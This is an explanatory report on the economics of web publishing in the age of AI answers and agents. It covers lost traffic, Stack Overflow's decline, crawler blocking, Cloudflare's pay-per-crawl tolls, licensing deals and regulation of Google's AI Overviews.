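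Koren and colleagues assume the 70% loss of reward in their model. The assumption fits Tailwind, which sells paid designs through its documentation, but not a package that a company maintains because its own products need it. They cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. They also leave out business software that charges directly for access.

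The 12% saving may be far too low. It is based on experiments in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 26–56%, and coding agents have improved since. According to the same paper, the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 1.96% in 2024 to 74.2% by early 2026. In the model, labour costs would have to fall to about a sixth of their old level to keep the number of new projects unchanged. Even then, developers would publish 70% fewer packages unless AI also made documentation and maintenance much cheaper, which it might.

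### Would paying creators solve the problem?

Payment helps creators less if a few AI companies buy most of the content. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) finds that even creators with strong property rights earn too little, because a powerful buyer can hold down the price. The most original creators lose most, since the buyer in the paper's model prefers typical material. As the AI improves, creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike, which eventually makes the AI worse. The model assumes a single dominant buyer, and competition among AI companies should make it harder to hold prices down.

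Paying creators can even speed up their replacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a photography platform that sells both photographers' pictures and AI images based on them. In the model, a requirement to pay photographers for training data changes the prices the platform sets, and more customers choose AI images. Photographers then earn more of their income from training data and less from selling pictures.

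*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents a model in which AI replaces labour in low-quality content but makes skilled labour more productive in high-quality content. An investigative reporter, for example, might produce more with AI's help. But low-quality content becomes so cheap to produce that the overall result is still "information pollution".

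### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit

Contributions have collapsed most clearly at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. According to PPC Land, the site received 2,183,926 questions in 2016, 1,336,266 in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 it received 1,442, compared with 207,204 in its busiest month, March 2014.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of this decline to around 2014, years before ChatGPT was released, and many newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. But questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three. Koren and colleagues cite a study that compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT reduced activity by about 25% within six months. This is strong evidence that AI caused much of the later fall, although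 nobody has measured its share of the whole decline.

Basic questions declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 54,600 questions, mostly to study the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI models had the most material to learn from.

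If the shares reported by Han and colleagues applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to 1,800 in December 2025. They conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but their percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study with more encouraging results from the early months. In data up to 2023, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

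Stack Overflow's contributors weren't paid, so lost advertising can't explain why they left. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer isn't posted publicly for others to read. Some of the questions no longer posted on the site would have been duplicates, but its archive will also lack answers about newer tools.

At Wikipedia, the evidence of fewer readers is much stronger than the evidence of fewer contributions. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views fell by roughly 8% in a year and blamed AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found only weaker evidence that editing fell after ChatGPT's launch. Readers sometimes become editors, so editing could still fall later.

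Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that Reddit communities gained contributions when Google's AI Overviews could cite them. Google doesn't let AI Overviews cite sexually explicit communities, although ordinary search results can still list them. The study compared these communities with the rest of Reddit before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Across 105,012 communities, daily comments rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4% in those that AI Overviews could cite, relative to those they couldn't.

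The effect was more than twice as large in communities focused on opinions and personal experience as in factual ones. An AI Overview can state the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still open the discussion. This advantage in comments disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which can answer follow-up questions.

The comparison makes a causal effect plausible, but anything else that changed activity in explicit communities could distort it. The study found no clear effect on new posts, so AI Overviews may have brought more people into existing discussions without leading to more new ones.

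### Cuts and closures among publishers

Accounts of the best-known cases rely mainly on the publishers' own explanations. UCLA Anderson Review reports the first two cases in the table, Xu and colleagues report Stereogum's, and both sources describe The Planet D, a travel blog. PPC Land reports on Bauer, a German media group.

| Publisher | What happened | How firm is the link to AI? |
|---|---|---|
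| Business Insider | Cut 21% of its staff after search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 | Weak. About two thirds of this period came before AI Overviews |
| Vox Media | Began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blaming the "decimation of search traffic" | Moderate for lost search traffic, but AI's share of that loss is unknown |
| The Planet D | Lost half its traffic in 2024 and closed after a fall of 90% | Moderate. The timing fits, but nobody has ruled out other causes |
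| Stereogum, a music site | Attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews | Weak to moderate. This is its own estimate |
| Bauer's German digital subsidiary | Bauer announced its closure, with the loss of 160 jobs | Moderate as a contributing cause. Bauer gave AI Overviews as one of three pressures |

The largest losses are hard to explain by AI Overviews alone. At the 40% loss of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Stereogum would have lost at most 40% of its visitors, and only if all of them came from searches with an AI Overview. Some sites will lose far more than average, but changes to Google's rankings or a weak advertising market could also have contributed.

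These are also cases that somebody chose to report. UCLA Anderson Review reports that at least three businesses Google invited to an October 2024 meeting for creators have since shut down, but small websites also closed before AI. To tell whether AI has increased closures, researchers would need to compare closure rates across many similar sites and count the new sites that opened.

A sale or a staff cut doesn't show how much less a publisher produces. Zhao and Berman found no sign that newspapers reduced hiring of editorial staff relative to other jobs in the 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the editorial share of their job advertisements rose. Publishers didn't produce more text, but the number of interactive elements on their pages grew by 68.1% relative to shopping sites. This fits a move towards material that AI can't easily summarise. However, the main analysis predates AI Overviews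 and covers 30 newspaper sites.

### Could new producers replace the ones that leave?

AI might lower the cost of good content enough to make up for lost income. The $2,000 grinder test now earns $1,440, so it would break even if AI reduced its cost by 28%. AI could draft and translate the article and check the tables, but it couldn't buy the grinders or measure their noise. If those tasks account for most of the $2,000, the saving will be too small.

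Much of the content that disappears may also be no great loss. Readers don't need another page on how to boil an egg, and some of these pages existed only to attract clicks from search engines. But useful pages also disappear if they don't cover their costs, so the only independent test of a product can disappear while a rewritten press release survives.

Publishers have also overstated the danger of new technology before. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers* argues that consistent evidence never supported their complaints about news aggregators such as Google News. When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, people there read about 20% less news, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. The aggregator had been helping readers find articles. But readers still had to open those articles, and an AI answer can make that unnecessary. ICLE accepts that early studies of AI Overviews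 show a measurable loss of traffic.

Print, broadcasting and the internet each made copying cheaper, yet people kept publishing new work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) notes that publishers, authors and lawmakers often responded by strengthening intellectual property rights. This history is therefore better evidence that production can survive such a change with new rules than without them.

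The decline may also have a natural limit. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) presents a model in which AI can't completely replace human creators because its quality depends on how much they produce. If reporters stop covering the stadium dispute, AI answers about it get worse, and people have more reason to pay a reporter. This works only if readers notice that the answers are worse. It may also work too slowly, because a newspaper that has closed would have to hire new reporters when demand returns, and they would need years to rebuild their predecessors' contacts at the city council.

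## Can site owners charge agents or shut them out?

Site owners can charge or refuse agents that identify themselves, but there is little public evidence that these charges have earned much. The large payments so far have come from contracts between AI companies and a few big publishers. Google is the hardest AI company to refuse, because most sites depend on its search traffic.

### Refusal notices and blocks

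The easiest way to refuse a bot is to name it in robots.txt. By mid-2025, 52.5% of the American sites in TollBit's data had disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 45.8% in Europe and 13.5% in Asia and the Pacific. The file lacks legal weight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block*.

Many AI bots request pages that sites forbid them to visit. TollBit found that these pages received 3.3% of AI bot requests in late 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives a later TollBit figure of around 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. But TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports 1.9 billion violations among 22 billion AI bot requests in the first half of 2026,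 or less than 9%. Either bots followed the rules more often or TollBit counted differently.

TollBit counts any request to a forbidden page as a violation, regardless of the bot operator's stated policy, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. This is a fair test of whether the notice keeps bots out, but a weaker test of misconduct, since someone who asks ChatGPT to open a page may expect it to open, as it would in a browser.

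A block is stronger because the site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare, refuses to send the page. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings would block training bots on pages with ads. *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet*, a summary by the reseller Softprom, adds that these settings admit search bots but block any crawler that combines search with training or agent use, which gives AI companies a reason to run a separate bot for each purpose.

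Blocks don't stop agents that pass for people, and some scraping companies advertise that they can defeat bot detection. New York's legislature has passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, but the governor had not yet signed it in August, according to TollBit (2026).

Blocking can also reduce a site's human readership. PPC Land (2026) reports a loss of 7% to 23% of weekly traffic, but the higher figure seems to come from an earlier version of Zhao and Berman's research. The current version gives about 7%.

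### How a page toll works

Cloudflare's toll system uses 402, a reply code that web standards reserved for payments long ago and that few sites had ever used. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the following steps:

1. A crawler requests a page and signs the request, so that an impostor can't run up a bill in its name.
2. If the page has a price, Cloudflare returns the code 402 and the price instead of the page.
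3. The crawler can repeat the request and state that it accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

A crawler can save a step by including a maximum price in its first request. If the site charges less, the crawler pays only the site's price.

A site can give each crawler free access, charge it or block it. If the site chooses to charge a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account, the crawler gets no content, just as if it were blocked, but the reply includes a notice that the operator could buy access.

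TollBit offers sites a similar service for free, redirecting bots to a paywall. Amazon's cloud business also lets sites charge per request and settles the payments in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026).

Cloudflare's system was still in closed testing in November 2026, with a minimum price of $0.001 per page. Rijo reports that Cloudflare hasn't named any crawler that pays or said what share of the money it keeps. TollBit sent 2.6 billion AI bot requests to its paywall in the first half of 2026, but those requests didn't necessarily lead to payment. If each request had brought in $0.001, TollBit's sites would have earned a combined $2.6 million in those six months.

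Some crawlers leave rather than pay. According to inblog's *Pay Per Crawl*, Stack Overflow adopted Cloudflare's system in February 2026 and reported that many unauthorised crawlers stopped trying once they received a 402 reply. Their leaving reduces the site's cost of serving bots but brings in no money.

### What toll would replace the lost income?

A human visit to the hypothetical site is worth 4.8 cents. If each agent visit displaces a fraction d of a human visit, the site breaks even when

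toll = d × 4.8 cents

If an agent visit displaces a fifth of a human visit and every agent pays, the toll must be 0.2 × 4.8, or 0.96 cents. If only one in ten pays, and the rest find the information elsewhere while still keeping their users away, the toll must be ten times as high because the paying agents have to cover the whole loss.

| Human visits displaced per agent visit | Toll if every agent pays | Toll if one in ten pays |
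|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.096 cents | 0.96 cents |
| 0.2 | 0.96 cents | 9.6 cents |
| 0.5 | 2.4 cents | 24 cents |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 48 cents |
| 10 | 48 cents | $4.80 |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which ten people switched to a research agent. The agent made 1,000 requests in place of 20 human ones. If every page was on a different site, each request displaced one-fiftieth of a visit. In the last row, an AI system fetches a page once and uses its copy to answer ten people who would otherwise each have visited.

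Cloudflare's minimum price of 0.1 cents is about a tenth of the 0.96-cent toll. It covers the loss only if an agent visit displaces at most about 2% of a human visit. The IAB Tech Lab used the same price as an example when it began work on payment standards in 2025, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab launches content monetization protocols for AI working group*. Sites can charge more, but there is no public record of what crawlers have agreed to pay.

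Some AI developers already spend more than 0.96 cents to get a page. Advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents each, according to TollBit (2026), which sells an alternative to scraping. The top price presumably applies to pages that are hard to reach, but a toll of about a cent still isn't absurd compared with what these services charge.

The figure of 4.8 cents per visit may be too high for the visits that agents displace. In Piano's data, the search visitors who disappeared in 2025 appeared to be worth about 45% as much in subscriptions as the average search visitor. If the same is true here, a displaced visit is worth 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.7 cents, and the toll in the main example falls to 0.74 cents.

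Even a well-chosen toll would currently earn the hypothetical site very little. At TollBit's ratio of one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, the site would get about 32,000 AI visits alongside its 1,000,000 human visits. It would earn $32 a month from a toll of $0.001 per AI visit, or about $310 from a toll of $0.0096, compared with its total income of $48,000.

Google's AI Overviews could cost the same site far more. If 30% of its visits come from Google and AI Overviews cut those by 19%, the site loses about $2,700 a month. It can't recover this by charging Google's search crawler, because if Google doesn't pay, its crawler can't get the pages and the site could drop out of Google's results.

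### Paying for use instead of access

Charging per fetch produces the wrong amount when AI systems keep copies, because a system might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every day and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a move towards "pay per use", according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. It said that more than half of the traffic from legitimate crawlers goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

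Cloudflare is testing two ways of paying sites for content. The search company Ceramic.ai pays a site each time the site's content appears in its search results, and shows the site which searches led to it. You.com lets an agent buy individual pieces of premium content as it needs them. Neither company's prices are public.

In *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. These hints save both sides money by preventing pointless requests. But a site that charges per fetch would earn less as a result, so the hints fit better with payment for use. Southern also reports that sites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting.

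Under revenue sharing, an AI company sets aside part of its income and divides it among publishers according to its own measure of what each contributed. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of Raptive calls a version of this "by far the best model" and compares it to music royalties. Revenue sharing aligns the two sides' interests because a publisher earns more when the AI company does.

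But there may be little revenue to share. In the earlier example, the company running Ben's shopping assistant earned 1 cent from an ad beside its answer. If it gave half of that to the dozen reviewers whose work it used, each would get about 0.04 cents. The reviewers would also have to trust the company's measure of their contributions. With a toll, a site can check each charge against its own server logs. Rijo describes this as the main attraction of charging for access.

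### Contracts and a common interface

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has a contract with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, as much as the hypothetical site would earn from a billion human visits. At $0.001 a page, OpenAI would have to fetch 50 billion pages a year to pay that much, more than all the AI bot requests TollBit would count in a year at the 2026 pace. Such contracts probably also cover archives, training rights and freedom from lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to the value of one page.

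Softprom counts more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the year to mid-2026. Most of the money goes to large publishing groups, because each contract takes lawyers and negotiation. A licence may also bring more traffic. TollBit found in 2025 that ChatGPT sent visitors at a much higher rate to publishers that had agreements with OpenAI, although OpenAI may have chosen publishers its users already liked.

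The IAB Tech Lab wants to make agreements with AI companies possible for smaller sites. In March 2026 it published a draft of its Content Monetization Protocol, or CoMP, a common interface through which sites and marketplaces tell AI systems what they offer and on what terms (IAB Tech Lab, 2026). A publisher that sets it up once can deal with any AI company that has also set it up. CoMP supports payment per crawl, per use and by outcome, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's CoMP spec forces LLMs to pay before they crawl*.

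CoMP can't stop a bot whose operator doesn't want to make a deal. The Tech Lab left bot control out of the interface, then found that many publishers had no plan for controlling bots. To help them, its draft guidance of May 2026 explains open access, partial controls and strict blocking to executives without technical training, including the work and cost each involves. A site has to decide which bots to admit, charge or refuse before CoMP is of much use to it.

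Selling access also creates legal risks. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that a site that charges crawlers could face different copyright and privacy claims than one whose content crawlers copied without permission. This matters most for forums, because their users wrote the material being sold.

### Why one site can't hold its price

Suppose two newspapers publish nearly the same report, and agents need it to answer 1,000 questions. If both charge 0.96 cents and the agents split evenly, each newspaper earns $4.80. If the first cuts its price to 0.9 cents, all the agents go there and it earns $9, while the second earns nothing. The second has reason to charge 0.8 cents in response. This can continue until the price barely covers the cost of sending the page. If that price were a hundredth of a cent, the two newspapers would share 10 cents instead of $9.60.

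A newspaper can't protect its human visits by blocking agents if a rival reports the same facts. The agents will read the rival's report, and people who get their answer from it still won't visit the newspaper that blocked them, which also loses the fee it could have charged. Free pages make the problem worse, because a public broadcaster or a manufacturer may give agents the same facts for nothing. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) points out that charging also affects which AI answers can mention a site.

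A site can hold its price if an AI company has no good substitute for it, like the scientific journal in the earlier example. The same is true of a service with live market data, a forum with millions of first-hand accounts, or a newspaper that people ask for by name. An exclusive story gives any newspaper this power for a few hours, until rivals rewrite it, since copyright doesn't cover facts. A shop that wants agents to buy its goods has no reason to charge them for access.

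Publishers could solve the problem by agreeing on a price, but competition law generally forbids rivals from doing that unless a government grants an exemption. One model for such an arrangement is the music collecting society, which licenses many songwriters' work together.

A shared default can have some of the same effect without an agreement on price. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of websites, so when it changes a setting, many sites refuse the same bots at once. This also gives Cloudflare a lot of influence over who can read the web. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) describes Cloudflare's policy as a new phase of "data enclosure", comparing it to fencing off land that had been open to everyone.

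### Refusing Google

A site loses little by blocking most AI companies, because they send it so few visitors. Google sends far more, and for years a site couldn't keep its pages out of AI Overviews without also harming its ordinary search listing. Google offered a control called Google-Extended, but it covered training for Gemini and answers in the Gemini app, not AI features in search.

Google was slow to offer publishers a way to refuse AI Overviews and still benefit from search. When British lawmakers asked whether publishers could do this, Google's representative gave no clear answer, according to Digiday. In February 2026, a Google executive called such a control a "huge engineering project" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers*). A month later, Google announced that it was working on one.

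On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, required Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Google must also credit publishers with clear links and give them data on how people respond to their material in AI features, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* (2026). Publishers can opt out of having their content used for training as well as in AI Overviews.

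The rule has two practical limits. Google has nine months, until March 2027, to let publishers opt out individual pages instead of whole sites. This would let a reviewer withhold an expensive test of ten grinders and leave available the pages that cost less to produce. Google also doesn't have to remove content its models absorbed before a publisher opted out, because that wasn't considered feasible, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026).

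Google began testing the new control on the day of the decision and had released it worldwide by the end of August, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). The engineering work had taken about half a year.

A site that opts out gets no visits or impressions from Google's AI features, as Google confirmed in Dawn's *UK allows websites to opt out of Google AI search*. Google says it doesn't use these choices to rank ordinary results (Erickson, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*). If so, a site can now opt out without losing its place in those results.

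A site that opts out alone gains little, because Google can write the AI Overview from other pages. A recipe site that opts out still loses ordinary search clicks to the AI Overview, and it gives up any visits from links inside the overview. If most recipe sites opted out, Google might show fewer or worse AI Overviews for recipes, and the sites could regain those clicks.

The CMA expects the opt-out to put publishers in "a stronger position to negotiate content deals". That is most plausible for publishers whose absence Google's users would notice. The rule doesn't set a price or guarantee payment.

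Google pays some publishers. Its pilot programme for AI features in news includes more than 200 publications, among them the Financial Times. It also pays more than 5,500 European publications for extended previews in search, including in AI features, and more than 2,800 partners through a separate news product. Outside news, it is testing payments to sites that make its AI answers fresher or more accurate. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares this test with Cloudflare's tolls and a Microsoft marketplace, which differ in how they pay sites and how much control and information they offer.

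These payments can come with conditions. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reports that Google told news publishers they would lose fees if they didn't share content for AI training. Using the new opt-out may therefore be expensive for a publisher that relies on the fees.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses their work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse without losing their place in search. The investigation also covers videos on YouTube, which Google owns. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

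American companies have made similar complaints in court. Chegg, which sells online study help, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in September 2025. Both accuse Google of using its power over search to obtain content for AI answers that replace visits to their sites. Google rejects the claims and says that AI Overviews send people to a wider range of sites. Google's new control weakens the argument that publishers have no choice, at least from now on, but it doesn't settle whether Google owes anything for earlier years.

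### Should an agent owe what its user would owe?

Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should have to pay only when the person it represents would. The agent could read any article that is free to that person, but would need the person's subscription to read articles for subscribers. They oppose charging agents for every request and would have sites limit how fast an agent can read instead of blocking it. Agents would have to disclose whom they represent and what they are looking for.

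Subscriptions for agents would be measured in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens. A person who reads 40 such articles a month uses about 52,000 tokens, while an agent that opens 100 of them to answer a single question uses about 130,000. Metering would therefore charge more for heavy use, even when all of it comes from one subscriber.

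The proposal works best for sites that charge their readers. On a free site, Anna owes no money, so her agent owes none either, but her own visit would have been worth 4.8 cents to the site on average. Limiting the agent's speed protects the server but doesn't make up for this loss. The principle could instead mean that the agent owes the value of the attention it replaces, which leads back to the break-even toll. But Anna never had a duty to look at the ads, so it would be odd to charge her agent for not looking at them.

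Site owners would also find it hard to check what an agent reports about its user. A company could describe commercial research as personal reading, or keep the article Anna paid for and use it to answer other people, even though her subscription covers only her own reading.

### Should sites restrict agents only in proportion to harm?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's right to choose the software that reads for them. A site can't normally insist that visitors use a particular browser, and the paper treats an agent as another such tool. The appeals court that lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent took a similar view of who was visiting Amazon.

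They argue that a site should restrict a user's agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and only if the restriction helps, no milder measure would work as well, and the costs don't outweigh the benefits. Fraud, server load, threats to privacy and the wish to keep a support group for humans only can justify a restriction, but protecting a company from competition can't. Agents would have to identify themselves as authorised, and sites would have to disclose how they treat agents so that users could switch to other sites.

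Suppose an agent makes 20 times as many requests as a person and slows a small site down. Under these rules the site could limit the agent's request rate or charge for the extra load, but it couldn't ban all agents if a limit would solve the problem. The rules wouldn't protect training crawlers, because they don't act for a user.

The most controversial point is that lost advertising may not count as a harm that justifies blocking. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers, which the law lets people use. But someone with an ad blocker still visits the site and may subscribe or start returning regularly. Sites can also refuse to show articles to people who block ads, and many do, so the comparison arguably supports a site's right to refuse agents.

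They also argue that an AI agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gains nothing for itself and isn't a lost customer. That is true of the software, but the company running it can earn subscription fees and advertising income from the answer. A publisher can reasonably object to supplying that company for free, even if it doesn't object to the user.

Pattison and colleagues accept that publishers need a new source of income, and they favour licences, marketplaces and tolls. They expect agents to make small payments practical, because software can judge whether an article is worth a cent without asking its user. They have little sympathy for large platforms that complain about lost advertising after years of showing publishers' work beside their own ads. That argument is much weaker when applied to a local newspaper or a hobbyist's site.

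Tolls burden people with little money. At the break-even toll of 0.96 cents a page, a research agent that opens 100 pages adds 96 cents to the cost of one question. An academic who wants to study 10 million pages would pay $96,000 at that toll, or $10,000 at Cloudflare's minimum price. A large AI company could easily pay that, so tolls might do little to restrain the biggest companies while protecting them from new competitors.

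Sites could reduce this harm by letting some visitors in for free. Cloudflare's system already allows exceptions for particular crawlers, but a small developer would have to ask each site for one, and most sites have no reason to spend time on it. A free allowance for every identified agent would be simpler. If each agent could read 100 pages a month on a site for free, most individual users would never have to pay, but a company that copied the whole site still would.
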